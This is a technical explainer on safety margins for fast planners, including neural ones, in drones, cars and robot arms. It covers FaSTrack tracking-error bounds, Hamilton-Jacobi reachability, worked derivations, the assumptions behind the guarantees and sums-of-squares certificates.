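# Safety margins for fast learned planners: tracking-error bounds, reachability and the containment of unverified AI

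## How a fast planner can run inside a precomputed safety margin

A precomputed safety margin is a bound on how far a robot can stray from its planned path. Engineers calculate it before the robot moves, using a detailed model of the robot and an assumed limit on wind and other disturbances. A planner that uses a much simpler model can then run at full speed, as long as it keeps its paths at least one margin away from every obstacle. Researchers in control theory developed the idea for drones and cars. It now also matters because the fast planner can be a neural network whose behaviour nobody has verified.

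Chen, Herbert and colleagues (2021), in *FaSTrack*, simulated a four-rotor drone that crosses a space with three obstacles and discovers them on the way. Its planner treats the drone as a point that can move at up to 0.5 metres per second along each axis and change velocity instantly. Such a point can fly straight at a wall and turn at a right angle just in front of it, but the drone would swing wide, towards the wall, because it has to tilt to direct part of its rotors' thrust sideways before it can build up sideways speed. In a blog post about the same work, also titled *FaSTrack*, Herbert, Fridovich-Keil and Tomlin compare this to a cyclist who follows a pedestrian's path towards a tree and hits it because the cyclist can't turn away at the last moment as the pedestrian can.

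Planning with a model that includes the tilting is the obvious remedy, but it can require far more computation. The detailed model of this drone has ten state variables: position, speed, tilt angle and tilt rate in each of two horizontal directions, plus height and vertical speed. Hamilton-Jacobi (HJ) reachability can find the safe states of such a model under every permitted wind by solving a partial differential equation for a worst-case game. The usual method solves the equation on a grid of states, and the computation grows exponentially with the number of variables, as Bansal, Chen and colleagues (2017) explain in *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability*. Fifty grid points per variable would give about $10^{17}$ points for ten variables. Chen and colleagues avoided this because the drone's equations separate into three independent parts with at most four variables each. Even so, the four-variable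 computations took about 12 hours on a laptop, while planning a path for the point took 5 milliseconds.

Roboticists commonly treat obstacles as a bit larger than they are instead. This helps, but the operator chooses the amount of padding by judgement rather than calculating it from the drone's thrust, its tilt limits or the wind, so nobody can say which manoeuvre or gust would carry the drone through it. A good margin also needs the right controller. In a simulation in *Planning, Fast and Slow* (Fridovich-Keil, Herbert and colleagues, 2017), a drone left the computed margin near an obstacle when it used a standard feedback controller, but stayed inside when it used the controller produced by the same computation as the margin.

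The layered design therefore computes both a margin and a table of control commands before the flight. A slow program takes the simple model, the detailed model and the limit on wind, and solves a chase in which the drone pursues the planned point while the point and the wind move in the way that makes pursuit hardest. In flight, the software enlarges every sensed obstacle by the margin and plans a path for the point. The drone may follow with any controller while it is well inside the margin, but must use the tabulated commands near the edge. For this drone the margin was about 0.9 metres, and the error stayed below that in a simulated flight with worst-case wind.

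The slow program needs no map or planned path because it uses only the drone's state relative to the plan. In the first *FaSTrack* paper, Herbert, Chen and colleagues (2017) could therefore offer the margin for use with any planner, including neural networks.

### The terms

The point is the *planning model*, the simple, low-dimensional model in which the fast planner works out a path. The ten-variable drone is the *tracking model*, the detailed model that stands for the real machine following the plan. The *tracking error* is the difference between the two at a given moment, say 40 centimetres to the left. The *tracking error bound* (TEB) is a set around the planned state that the machine provably never leaves, here a box that reaches about 0.9 metres from the point. Li, Kurtz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Hierarchical Planning and Tracking*, define it this way: a set $\mathcal{O}$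 is a TEB from a set of starting errors $\mathcal{I}$ if

$$e(0)\in\mathcal{I}\;\Rightarrow\; e(t)\in\mathcal{O}\ \text{ for all } t\ge 0,$$

for every planning input $v\in\mathcal{V}$ and every disturbance $d\in\mathcal{D}$.

Because the guarantee holds for "every planning input", it covers any planner whose inputs stay in the permitted set $\mathcal{V}$. For the drone, $\mathcal{V}$ contains velocities of up to 0.5 metres per second per axis, so a planner that moves its point at 0.8 along any axis loses the guarantee. The guarantee also assumes that wind, friction and other outside influences stay within the *disturbance bound* $\mathcal{D}$, here a wind of up to 0.1 metres per second in each direction. If the wind blows at 0.3, this assumption fails and the theorem no longer applies.

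A *reachable set* contains all the states that a system can reach, or that an opponent can force it into, within a given time. Bansal and colleagues give the example of two aircraft that must stay five miles apart. The set to avoid contains every configuration from which one aircraft can come within five miles of the other, whatever the other does.

An *invariant set* is a set of states that the right control can keep the system in forever. A car driving at a wall at 30 metres per second, with brakes that slow it by 6 metres per second every second, needs 75 metres to stop. At 80 metres from the wall it is inside the invariant set, and at 60 metres it is outside, although it has not hit anything yet. The invariant set and the braking rule that keeps the car in it together form a *safety envelope*.

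*Conservatism* is the safe behaviour that a margin rules out because the margin does not guarantee its safety. With a margin of 0.9 metres on either side of the point, the drone may not enter a gap 1.7 metres wide, even on a still day when it would pass through safely.

### Four mismatches

The TEB covers only the difference between the planning model and the tracking model, so it doesn't account for anything the tracking model leaves out. *Your Model Already Knows* (2026) describes a robot arm that takes its commands from a vision-language-action model, a neural network that turns camera images and a written instruction into movements. A safety filter checks each proposed movement and changes it if necessary, using a simple model that contains only the hand. Safety carries over to the full arm only up to the error a lower-level controller makes in following the hand commands, and the evidence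 about that error is experimental, with no proven bound. The elbow and upper arm, which the simple model leaves out, still hit things occasionally.

The tracking model can also differ from the real machine. Chen and colleagues state that they assume a perfectly representative tracking model. *A General Safety Framework for Learning-Based Control in Uncertain Robotic Systems* (Fisac, Akametalu and colleagues, 2017) describes an experiment in which such an assumption failed. The team flew a small drone up and down near the floor under a safety controller that allowed for unmodelled accelerations of up to 2 metres per second squared in either direction, more than enough to cover the model's error in ordinary flight. When they switched on a fan, the drone struck the ground repeatedly, because the model did not include the fan, even though the computation was correct. After the team added a check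 that compared measured disturbances with the assumed bound during flight, the drone stayed out of the disturbed air and did not crash.

The survey *Physical AI* (2026) warns that small tracking errors do not prove a model valid, since a bad model can also give small errors in calm conditions. In *Reachset-Conformant System Identification*, Lützow and Althoff (2024) state that a safety proof carries over from the model to the real system if and only if the model's reachable set contains everything the real system can do, in every possible test case and at every time step. Engineers can widen the model's uncertainty until all their recorded measurements fit. Because the recordings are finite, this checks the condition without proving it in general.

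The sensed state of the world can also differ from the actual one. In *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety*, Miao, Darir and Mitra (2026) address this with a method that assumes the controller is safe under perfect perception. It replaces the single estimate of a car's state with a set of states that could have produced the same reading, and the car acts on the riskiest of them. They tested it on 45 simulated cruise-control scenarios in which a car with learned vision had broken its safety rule. The method prevented the violation in 33 of them and increased travel time by 2.8% on average. The researchers attribute the other 12 failures to sets, learned from data, that did not always contain the true state.

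Perception errors are not always the main cause of collisions, though. In one test in *Multi-Link Safety Filtering for VLA Policies Around Moving Hazards* (2026), a robot arm with a safety filter collided in 22.44% of runs when the filter estimated a hazard's shape and motion from images, and in 18.43% when it received both exactly.

Time is the mismatch that proofs most often leave out. A filter that needs $T$ seconds to compute a command does so for a state that the machine has left by the time the command takes effect. Ogri, Owolabi and colleagues (2026), in *Compute-Constrained Safety Filters with Neuromorphic Event Triggering*, work out the price for linear systems. Suppose the old command can lose its safety reserve at a rate of at most $a$ while the computer works, and the new command at a rate of at most $b$. The filter must then demand a reserve $\delta$ with

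$$(a+b)\,T < \delta < \delta_{\text{feas}},$$

plus a small allowance on the left for the trigger that starts each computation. The ceiling $\delta_{\text{feas}}$ is the largest reserve that the permitted commands can supply in every safe state. So computing time turns directly into margin, and if $(a+b)T$ reaches the ceiling, no choice of $\delta$ gives a guarantee. The engineer then needs a faster computer or a slower machine.

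Computation is only part of the delay. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (2026) lists the delays for a demonstration robot that stops when a light curtain detects someone: 11 milliseconds for the curtain, 4 to 10 for the input module, 15 to 40 for the safety controller's cycle, and 30 to 39 for the wireless link, whose watchdog timer can allow up to 192. Reception and the mechanical stop add to this total. A tighter watchdog setting allows a smaller separation between the robot and people.

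On a real machine these errors occur together. During a test in *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (2026), model mismatch and measurement noise caused a delivery robot's computed safety value to drop below zero near a pedestrian, which means the robot had left its computed safe set. An extra buffer in the collision radius prevented contact.

### Worst-case and statistical guarantees

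A worst-case guarantee holds for every disturbance within the bound, however unlikely. HJ reachability provides such guarantees by modelling the wind as an opponent that can respond immediately to each control. Real wind doesn't respond to the controls, but as Bansal and colleagues point out, one of the possible winds happens to be the worst for the chosen control, and the guarantee has to cover it.

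A statistical guarantee allows failure but limits its probability. Sangeerth, Lavaei and Jagtap (2026), in *Towards Certified Sim-to-Real Transfer via Stochastic Simulation-Gap Functions*, use data to bound the gap between a simple model and a detailed simulator, and design a controller that meets its specification in the simulator "with high confidence". Extending that guarantee to the real machine takes a further step. *Contextual Safety Reasoning and Grounding for Open-World Robots* (2026) bounds the rate of safe runs, with high probability, for a robot that sometimes fails to detect a dangerous area.

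In practice the two types mix, and the mixture is easy to misread. In another flight, Fisac and colleagues solved a worst-case game but took the disturbance bound from a 95% confidence interval fitted to flight data. After 10 seconds of data, the bound was too narrow and the safe set was too large. The drone's measurements kept approaching the edge of the bound, and the safety controller held the drone away from the floor until a new fit, on 20 seconds of data, gave a better set. The 95% applied at each state separately, so it did not mean a 95% chance of a safe flight. Many worst-case theorems have a similar weakness, because their guarantees depend on an estimated number.

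### Why learned planners raise the stakes

An engineer can read a conventional planner's code and form some idea of the paths it will produce, but nobody can list in advance what a neural network will propose. Fisac and colleagues note that the inner workings of such networks are hard to interpret, and that small differences between training and use can disrupt their behaviour. Developers also retrain and replace them often, and a proof about one network's behaviour is of little use for the next version. A bound that holds for every permitted input still applies when the network changes, so the drone's 12-hour computation stays valid until someone changes the drone, the speed limit or the assumed wind.

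In an extreme test, the same group set all of a learned controller's weights to zero, so it began by letting the drone fall. At the edge of the safe set, the safety controller took over, applied full thrust and stopped the drone a small distance above the floor. After about a minute of such interventions, the learned controller was roughly following its target path, and the drone had never crashed.

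That protection depended on a model that people had supplied. *SAD-Flower* (2025) pairs a learned planner with dynamics that can also be learned from data. When they are, a safety claim first needs a bound on how far the learned dynamics can differ from the real machine's.

The design's value depends on whether its guarantee holds for any planner that keeps to its permitted inputs, even a badly trained or hostile one, and on how much room and speed the system loses as a result. These are hard to separate, because a margin that holds for any planner has to allow for the worst plan the planning model permits, and a higher speed limit permits worse plans. Fridovich-Keil and colleagues found that their faster planning models crossed open space quickly but had margins too wide for narrow passages. Their drone carried several planning models and switched to a slower one near obstacles.

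## Proof by a pursuit game: how FaSTrack computes the margin

FaSTrack, short for Fast and Safe Tracking, produced the drone's 0.9-metre margin. Herbert and colleagues introduced the method in 2017, and Chen and colleagues generalised it in 2021. The margin is the largest gap that the planned point can force between itself and the machine chasing it. For a machine that moves along a straight line, a few lines of algebra are enough to find this gap.

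### A machine on a line

Fridovich-Keil and colleagues use the example of a machine that controls its acceleration and follows a point that controls its velocity directly. Let the machine accelerate at up to $a$ in either direction, and let the point move at any speed up to $v$ and reverse at any moment. Write $x$ for the machine's position minus the point's, and $w$ for the machine's velocity. Then

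$$\dot x = w-u_p,\qquad \dot w = u_s,\qquad |u_p|\le v,\quad |u_s|\le a,$$

where $u_p$ is the planner's input and $u_s$ the machine's.

Suppose the point moves right at full speed $v$ for a long time. The machine must also reach speed $v$, or it falls further and further behind. If the point then reverses, the machine is still moving right, so their relative speed is $2v$. The machine needs $2v/a$ seconds to reverse its own velocity, and the relative speed averages $v$ over that time. The gap therefore changes by $v\times 2v/a = 2v^2/a$, which no controller can prevent. At best, the machine trails the point by $v^2/a$ before the reversal and ends up $v^2/a$ on the other side of it, so the worst error is at least $v^2/a$.

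It is also no more than that. If the machine accelerates left as hard as it can while the point runs left, the gap on the right peaks at

$$h(x,w)=x+\frac{(w+v)^2}{2a}.$$

The gap on the left peaks at the mirror image, $-x+(v-w)^2/2a$. Requiring both peaks to stay at or below $v^2/a$ gives a lens-shaped region between two parabolas:

$$-\frac{v^2}{a}+\frac{(v-w)^2}{2a}\;\le\; x\;\le\;\frac{v^2}{a}-\frac{(v+w)^2}{2a}.$$

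When the machine reaches the right-hand parabola, it accelerates left at $a$, and $h$ changes at the rate

$$\dot h=(w-u_p)-(w+v)=-(v+u_p)\le 0,$$

because $u_p$ is never below $-v$. So $h$ cannot rise past its limit, whatever the point does. The left-hand parabola works the same way with full acceleration to the right. The two commands don't conflict at the tips of the lens, where the parabolas meet, because at each tip one of the two peaks cannot rise under any acceleration. The lens is an invariant set, and half its width, $v^2/a$, is the TEB.

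With $a=2$ m/s², the margin is 0.5 metres for a point that moves at up to 1 m/s, and 2 metres at 2 m/s. Doubling the speed limit quadruples the margin. This value of $a$ is realistic for a small drone, since the one in the experiments of Fridovich-Keil and colleagues could accelerate up or down at up to 2 m/s². Its sideways acceleration was limited to about 1.5 m/s² because it could tilt by only 0.15 radians, which gives a sideways margin of 0.67 metres at 1 m/s.

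Disturbances act on both quantities. A wind that can shift the machine at up to $d_v$ adds to the speed at which the point can get away, and a force that can take away up to $d_a$ of acceleration weakens the pursuit, so the half-width becomes

$$\frac{(v+d_v)^2}{a-d_a}.$$

For $v=1$, $a=2$, $d_v=0.2$ and $d_a=0.5$, the margin is $1.44/1.5=0.96$ metres, almost twice its value in still air. If $d_a$ rises to 1.5, the margin grows to 2.88 metres, and once $d_a$ reaches $a$, there is no finite margin.

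Now suppose there are no disturbances and the planner keeps the point's acceleration within $a$. If the machine starts at the point's position with the same velocity, it can copy the point's acceleration and keep the error at zero. So in this example the whole 0.5 metre margin is needed only because the analysis assumes nothing about the planner except its top speed. A designer who also assumes the acceleration limit can remove the margin, but the guarantee then holds only for planners that obey that limit.

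### The same chase in more dimensions

The line formula gives too small a margin for a real drone. With the speed, tilt and wind limits of the ten-variable drone, it gives about 0.1 metres, while the computed margin is about 0.9 metres. One reason is that the formula assumes the drone can accelerate immediately, when it actually has to tilt first. Adding the tilt gives equations that are impractical to solve by hand, so FaSTrack solves them on a grid.

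The first step is to describe the machine relative to the plan. If $s$ is the state of the tracking model and $p$ the state of the planning model, the relative state is

$$r=\Phi\,(s-Qp).$$

The matrix $Q$ fills up the shorter vector $p$ with zeros so that the subtraction makes sense. The transformation $\Phi$ is a change of coordinates that makes the motion of $r$ depend on nothing but $r$ and the inputs:

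$$\dot r=g(r,u_s,u_p,d),$$

where $d$ is the disturbance. For the drone, $\Phi$ leaves everything as it is. Chen and colleagues also treat a car whose tracking model has five variables (two for position, then heading, speed and turn rate). Its planning model has only position and heading and drives at a constant speed. Here $\Phi$ rotates the difference into the planning car's own frame, so that "slightly ahead and to the left" is the same $r$ on any street and in any direction of travel. For some pairs of models a suitable $\Phi$ may be hard to find.

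The car's relative state still has five entries. Three are errors in position and heading. The other two are the car's own speed and turn rate, which the planning model lacks. They determine how quickly an error can grow, as $w$ did on the line.

Next the designer chooses an error function $l(r)$, which gives the size of the error in state $r$. For the car, it is the squared distance between the two positions, ignoring heading. For the drone, it is the largest of the squared errors along the three axes, which lets the computation be split by axis. An error function can also include velocity if the planner has to respect speed limits.

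The chase then assigns a value to every starting state:

$$V(r,T)=\sup_{\gamma_p,\gamma_d}\;\inf_{u_s(\cdot)}\;\max_{t\in[0,T]} l\big(\xi(t)\big).$$

Here $\xi(t)$ is the relative state at time $t$ of a chase that began at $r$. $V(r,T)$ is the largest error that occurs within $T$ seconds when the machine's control is chosen to keep the error as small as possible and the plan and the disturbance are chosen to make it as large as possible. The strategies $\gamma_p$ and $\gamma_d$ may depend on the machine's control at the same instant, but not on its future controls. Bansal and colleagues call this an instantaneous informational advantage. The advantage has no effect in the models of Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, because the machine's control, the plan and the disturbance enter the equations as separate terms, so the order in which they are chosen doesn't matter.

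To compute $V$, the solver begins with a horizon of zero, where the worst error is simply the present one and $V=l$. It then lengthens the horizon by a small step $\delta$:

$$V(r,T+\delta)\approx\max\Big\{\,l(r),\;\min_{u_s}\max_{u_p,d}V\big(r+\delta\,g(r,u_s,u_p,d),\,T\big)\Big\}.$$

The worst error from $r$ is either the error now or the worst error from wherever the next step leads. As $\delta$ shrinks to zero, this rule becomes the Hamilton-Jacobi variational inequality that Chen and colleagues solve:

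$$\max\Big\{\frac{\partial \tilde V}{\partial t}+H,\;\; l(r)-\tilde V(r,t)\Big\}=0,$$

with $\tilde V(r,0)=l(r)$ and

$$H=\min_{u_s}\max_{u_p,d}\;g(r,u_s,u_p,d)\cdot\nabla\tilde V.$$

Each input ranges over its permitted set, which for the planner is $\mathcal U_p$. Time runs backwards from 0 to $-T$, and $V(r,t)=\tilde V(r,-t)$. The first entry sets how fast the value rises as the horizon lengthens, wherever a larger error is still to come. The second keeps the value from falling below the present error.

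If the machine is agile enough, lengthening the horizon eventually changes nothing. For the drone this happened at 3.5 seconds. The settled function $V_\infty(r)$ is the worst error ever reached from $r$, over all future time. Its smallest value, $\underline V=\min_r V_\infty(r)$, is the smallest worst-case error that any controller can guarantee, and the TEB is the set of states that achieve it:

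$$\mathcal B=\{\,r: V_\infty(r)\le\underline V\,\}.$$

On the line, with $l=|x|$, the value is $v^2/a$ everywhere in the lens and larger outside it, so the lens is the lowest level set of $V_\infty$. For the car, the computed $\underline V$ is about 0.004. This is a squared distance, and its square root, about 0.063, is close to the margin of about 0.065 that Chen and colleagues report in the simulation's units of length. Because the grid solution is approximate, they define the set with $\underline V+\epsilon$, for some small $\epsilon$, instead of $\underline V$.

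The planner's model doesn't include tilt angles or turn rates, so the software passes it only the error part of the TEB, meaning every error $e$ that occurs in $\mathcal B$ with some value of the machine's other variables. This discards information. On the line, for example, the planner keeps $v^2/a$ clear on both sides even when the machine's velocity rules out an error that large on one side.

The same table of values supplies the controller. The gradient $\nabla V$ points in the direction in which the worst error grows, and the optimal tracking command pushes against it as hard as the worst opponent allows:

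$$u_s^*(r)=\arg\min_{u_s}\;\max_{u_p,d}\;g(r,u_s,u_p,d)\cdot\nabla V(r).$$

For the small drone of Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, this command is always one of the extremes, as it is on the edge of the lens. Inside the lens, $V$ is flat, so its gradient is zero and all commands are equally good under the formula. This agrees with the rule that any controller will do there.

### Why the machine never leaves the set

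The proof is short. Let all three players do their best from a state $r$, and look at the chase again after $t'$ seconds. The future that remains is part of the future that lay ahead at the start, and the largest error in a part cannot exceed the largest error in the whole:

$$V_\infty(r)=\max_{t\ge 0} l(\xi^*(t))\;\ge\;\max_{t\ge t'} l(\xi^*(t))=V_\infty(\xi^*(t')).$$

So $V_\infty$ never rises along the path. A machine that starts with $V_\infty(r)\le\underline V$ still satisfies the inequality at $t'$ and is therefore still in $\mathcal B$.

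Both FaSTrack papers state this proposition for a plan and a disturbance that play as well as possible, and add that weaker play only helps the machine. The variational inequality shows why. Once $V$ has settled, its time derivative is zero, so the min-max term $H$ cannot be positive. If the machine uses $u_s^*$, then for every permitted $u_p$ and $d$

$$\dot V=\nabla V_\infty\cdot g(r,u_s^*,u_p,d)\le 0.$$

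A planner that wanders, stops or doubles back cannot push $V$ up any more than the perfect evader can. (At kinks in $V$ the gradient does not exist, and the argument there needs more careful mathematics.)

The same reasoning applies to every level of $V_\infty$, so a machine that starts with a larger value keeps a larger bound. This matters at take-off, because a machine directly on top of the planned point can still be outside the TEB. On the line, if the point reverses when $x=0$ and $w=v$, the machine overshoots by $2v^2/a$, twice the margin. A drone that hovers over its starting point is fine, but software that moves the point during a flight has to check the whole relative state first. The 2017 version of the algorithm moved the point onto the drone after every step, while the 2021 version keeps the point on its plan.

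### When the value does not settle

For the machine on a line, $V$ keeps growing with the horizon if the disturbance can cancel all of the machine's acceleration. When Chen and colleagues simulated an eight-variable drone following a point with inertia, the value function had not converged after a horizon of 15 seconds. When they wrote, how to tell in advance which pairs of models would lead to convergence was still an open question.

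Their answer is a bound for a limited time. With horizon $T$ and $\underline V=\min_r V(r,T)$, they define a set for each elapsed time $\tau$:

$$\mathcal B(\tau)=\{\,r:V(r,T-\tau)\le\underline V\,\}.$$

A state belongs to $\mathcal B(\tau)$ if the worst error over the remaining $T-\tau$ seconds stays within $\underline V$. The sets grow as the remaining time shrinks. The proof is the earlier one, adapted to sets that change with time. A machine in $\mathcal B(t)$ at time $t$ is in $\mathcal B(t')$ at every later time $t'\le T$, because the largest error over $[t,T]$ is at least the largest error over $[t',T]$.

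The planner can therefore leave less room around the next half-second of its path than around the part after it. At each cycle, the software finds the smallest $\tau$ whose set contains the current state. If the wind and the plan have been milder than the worst case, that $\tau$ is less than the elapsed time, and the software sets its clock back to $\tau$, which extends the protection. This isn't guaranteed to happen, so the protection is proven for only $T$ seconds. The simulated flight took 13.4 seconds, just within the 15-second horizon.

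### The loop in flight

During the flight the software repeats a short cycle:

1. It adds newly sensed obstacles to its map.
2. It enlarges every obstacle by the TEB. A quicker variant extends each obstacle by the TEB's greatest reach along each axis, which costs a little extra room.
3. The planner works out where the point should go next among the enlarged obstacles.
4. The software computes $r$ from the machine's state and the point's next state.
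5. If $r$ is on the boundary of the TEB, the machine uses the tabulated command $u_s^*$. Otherwise any controller may steer, for example one that saves fuel.
6. The point moves on, and the cycle begins again.

The cycle ends when the point reaches the goal region, which the software has shrunk by one TEB so that the machine is also inside the real goal.

The expensive part is over before take-off. For the car, planning took about 66 milliseconds per cycle and finding the tracking command about 2.

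Step 5 is exact only for a controller that checks continuously. A digital controller checks at intervals, every 0.1 seconds in the 2017 simulation, and the machine could cross the boundary between two checks. Chen and colleagues leave this problem to existing methods for sampled control. In their car and drone simulations, they switched to the tabulated command early, once the error exceeded roughly a quarter of the TEB, and the errors stayed below the bound.

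### What the sensors have to see

An obstacle that first appears inside the margin voids the guarantee, so the sensors must detect obstacles before they are that close. If the point can stop at once, Chen and colleagues require a sensing range of one TEB plus the greatest distance the point can cover in one planning step. When a new obstacle blocks the plan, the point stops at least one TEB away from it. The machine stays within one TEB of the point, so the guarantee still holds. Fridovich-Keil and colleagues use the full replanning time as the step. For the drone with a 0.9-metre margin, a replanning time of one second at 0.5 m/s would require a range of 1.4 metres along each axis.

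These figures describe what must be known around the point, but the sensor is on the machine, which can be a full margin behind it. A range measured from the machine is safe in every case only if it covers two margins plus the step, which is the condition in the 2017 paper. The drone in that paper had a margin of 0.81 metres and a sensor range of 2 metres, which was enough. The 2021 drone sensed obstacles at 1.5 metres, which is enough when measured from the point but not when measured from the machine.

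Both conditions are harder to meet at higher speeds. On the line with $a=2$ m/s², a point that moves at 2 m/s and replans every half-second needs 3 metres under the shorter condition and 5 metres under the longer one.

A planner that cannot stop at once must also be *recursively feasible*, which means that every plan it starts leaves it with another safe plan to follow. The car's planning model, for example, always drives at 0.1 and can only steer, so an obstacle that appears just outside the margin may leave no path that avoids it. The car could meet the requirement by ending every plan where it has room to circle. At its maximum turn rate of 1.5 radians per second, the circle has a radius of about 0.067, and the circle plus the margin must fit into space that the sensors have already found to be free.

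Chen and colleagues refer to two methods for such planners. *Safely Probabilistically Complete Real-Time Planning and Exploration in Unknown Environments* (2018) describes a framework that wraps around an existing planner and keeps it recursively feasible among unknown, static obstacles. The framework also aims to keep the goal safely reachable if it was so at the start. In *An Efficient Reachability-Based Framework for Provably Safe Autonomous Navigation in Unknown Environments* (2019), the vehicle recomputes its reachable set while moving, as it senses more of its surroundings.

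The example on the line shows a trade-off between margin and sensing. A point that can stop and reverse instantly needs a margin of $v^2/a$ on both sides of the path. A point that brakes and accelerates within $a$ needs no margin in still air, but it needs $v^2/2a$ to stop, which is 0.25 metres at 1 m/s and 1 metre at 2 m/s. The planner therefore gains room beside its path but gives up some of it in front, where it must sense obstacles early enough to stop.

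### Learned planners and the assumptions behind the proof

A learned planner needs no separate proof, because the variational inequality maximises over every input in $\mathcal U_p$ at every moment. The derivation does not depend on how the planner chooses its inputs.

Two pieces of ordinary software are still needed between the network and the machine. The first turns the network's output into a motion that the planning model permits. Chen and colleagues do this for a conventional planner that grows random trees of paths. Its paths are purely geometric, so the software adds timing that respects the speed limit on each axis. The same step would work for waypoints from a network. The second piece checks the path against the enlarged obstacles. This check is needed because the TEB limits only the distance between machine and plan. If a network plans a path through a wall, the machine will stay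 within 0.9 metres of that path and hit the wall. When a path fails the check, the point has to stop or take another path that passes. The 2019 framework for unknown environments ran with a learned planner, both in simulation and on a real vehicle.

The proof depends on four assumptions, and the line example shows roughly how much each one matters. With $a=2$ and $v=1$, the margin is 0.5 metres in still air.

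- The planner's inputs stay within their limits. If the point actually moves at 1.5 m/s, the machine needs 1.13 metres.
- The tracking model is correct. If the machine can only manage 1.5 m/s², for example because of a weak battery, it needs 0.67 metres.
- Sensing is perfect. The controller looks up its command from the measured relative state, so an error in that measurement can select the wrong command as well as misplace an obstacle. Chen and colleagues hoped to add bounds for sensing error later. They also treated only obstacles that stand still.
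- The disturbance stays within its bound.

*Safe Returning FaSTrack with Robust Control Lyapunov-Value Functions* (Gong, Li and Herbert, 2024) examines what happens when the last assumption fails briefly, say in a sudden gust. The gust carries the machine out of the TEB to a higher level of $V$. Every level is invariant, so the machine will not drift beyond the new one once the gust is over, but the original theorem does not guarantee that it ever returns to the TEB. To stay safe, the planner would have to enlarge its obstacles to match the higher level from then on. The planner could instead allow for stronger gusts from the start, but a larger disturbance bound means a larger TEB, and the enlarged obstacles may block every path.

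Their remedy changes the value function so that an error counts for more the later it occurs, by a factor that grows as $e^{\gamma t}$. If the new value is finite at some state, the machine can return to the TEB from there, and its distance from the set obeys

$$\mathrm{dist}(t)\le k\,e^{-\gamma t}\,\mathrm{dist}(0).$$

The constant $k$ can exceed 1, so the machine may move further away before it returns. The software allows for this by placing the planned point closer to the machine than to any obstacle, which is possible because the point is not a physical object. In a simulation where a gust pushed a drone towards an obstacle, the drone recovered with the new method but crashed with both the planner-switching version of FaSTrack and a standard predictive controller. The proof still assumes that the gust itself does not cause the collision. Gong and colleagues also moved the point ahead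 in open space to speed up the drone, which flew up to 20% faster than under the original method.

The fifth assumption is that the computer has solved the inequality accurately enough. In *Captivity-Escape Games as a Means for Safety in Online Motion Generation*, Bohn, Hess and Hohmann (2025) point out that the grid method does not ensure an accurate margin, which they regard as a safety risk. They compared it with their own method, which traces the boundary of the set directly, for a car driving at a constant 1 m/s behind a slower point. When the point moved at 0.1 m/s, the two sets coincided. At 0.5 m/s their boundaries differed slightly, which they tentatively attribute to the grid smoothing away a kink in the true boundary. The small $\epsilon$ in the definition of the TEB may well cover errors of this kind, but neither FaSTrack paper gives a rule for choosing it, so the guarantee that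 is exact for the mathematical $V$ is only approximate for the table stored on the machine.

### The cost of the computation

The car's five variables needed a grid of $31\times31\times45\times27\times47$ points, or about 55 million. Solving the inequality on this grid took about 23 hours and 2 gigabytes of memory on a desktop computer. Chen and colleagues consider five variables the limit for the HJ method. A sixth variable with 40 grid points would multiply the time and memory by about 40, to more than five weeks and about 80 gigabytes.

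The size of the computation depends more on the structure of the equations than on the number of variables. The six-variable drone of Fridovich-Keil and colleagues splits into three independent two-variable parts, two of them identical, and the whole computation took 4 minutes and 15 seconds. The eight-variable drone splits into two four-variable parts. It took about 30 hours and 17 gigabytes because the time-varying bound needs a separate table for each of 75 moments. The five-variable car does not split into parts like these.

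High accuracy also takes a lot of computing time. In the comparison by Bohn and colleagues, the solver handled only three variables, but with a grid spacing of one millimetre. It used 87 hours of processor time for the slower point and 319 hours for the faster one, while their own method took 18 seconds.

The grid is infeasible for a vehicle with a dozen variables that cannot be split into smaller subsystems, so others have looked for methods that need less computation to find a bound. Li and colleagues, for example, train neural networks to do this and then check them with a solver.

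## Bounds for systems too large to solve exactly

A grid stores a value of $V$ for every combination of the model's variables. With 40 points per variable, eight variables need 6.6 trillion values, which would fill 26 terabytes at four bytes each. Halving the spacing to improve accuracy multiplies the number of points by 64 for six variables, and the usual solvers then also need time steps half as long. Researchers have solved problems with seven variables on very coarse grids, but Bansal and Tomlin (2020) point out in *DeepReach* that numerical errors then build up quickly.

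A margin requires much less information than the exact values of $V$. The machine can be kept inside a set if, at every point on the set's boundary, some permitted control stops it from leaving. A designer can therefore guess a set with a simple shape and test only its boundary.

### Sums of squares

Singh, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Robust Tracking with Model Mismatch for Fast and Safe Planning*, turn this test into a computation. They look for a polynomial $V(r)$ of the relative state and a polynomial controller $K(r)$ such that

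$$V(r)=1,\quad u_p\in\mathcal U_p\quad\Rightarrow\quad \dot V(r,K(r),u_p)<0.$$

If $V$ is falling everywhere on the surface $V=1$, whatever the planner does, a machine that starts inside that surface cannot leave. The set $V\le 1$ is therefore invariant, and its extent in the error variables is a TEB. This TEB is usually larger than the tightest one because a low-degree polynomial cannot take every shape.

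The machine on a line shows how much the shape can cost. Its exact set is a lens with pointed tips, and the simplest polynomial alternative is a tilted ellipse:

$$V(x,w)=\Big(\frac{x}{X}\Big)^2+\Big(\frac{w+vx/X}{W}\Big)^2=1.$$

The ellipse reaches furthest right at $x=X$, $w=-v$. At that point a small change in $w$ leaves $V$ unchanged, so acceleration doesn't help. The machine must therefore already be moving left as fast as the point can, which determines the ellipse's tilt. Trying different heights $W$ shows that the narrowest ellipse to pass the test has $W\approx v/3$ and $X\approx 1.46\,v^2/a$. For $v=1$ m/s and $a=2$ m/s², the margin grows from 0.5 metres to 0.73 metres, even with the best possible controller.

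For larger models, the difficulty is to check the inequality at every point of the surface. Deciding whether a polynomial is never negative is NP-hard, which means that no known method stays fast on all large cases. There is an easier condition that is sufficient: a polynomial that equals a sum of squares of other polynomials can't be negative. For example, $x^2+2x+2=(x+1)^2+1$. A polynomial $p$ is a sum of squares exactly when

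$$p(x)=z(x)^{\top}Q\,z(x)$$

for a vector $z$ of monomials and a matrix $Q$ with no negative eigenvalues. Finding such a $Q$ is a semidefinite program, a type of convex optimisation problem that standard software solves.

To restrict the check to the surface and to permitted planner inputs, Singh and colleagues describe the permitted inputs by inequalities $g_i(u_p)\le 0$ and require that

$$-\dot V+L\,(V-1)+\sum_i L_i\,g_i\quad\text{is a sum of squares}.$$

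Here $L$ may be any polynomial, but the $L_i$ must be sums of squares. On the surface, $V-1$ is zero, and for permitted inputs every $L_i g_i$ is zero or negative. The whole expression is never negative, so $-\dot V$ can't be negative there either. The planner's input is an ordinary variable in this expression, so a single certificate covers every permitted planner. A second certificate of the same kind shows that the output of $K$ stays within the machine's control limits, and a third encloses the set in an ellipsoid whose volume the program minimises.

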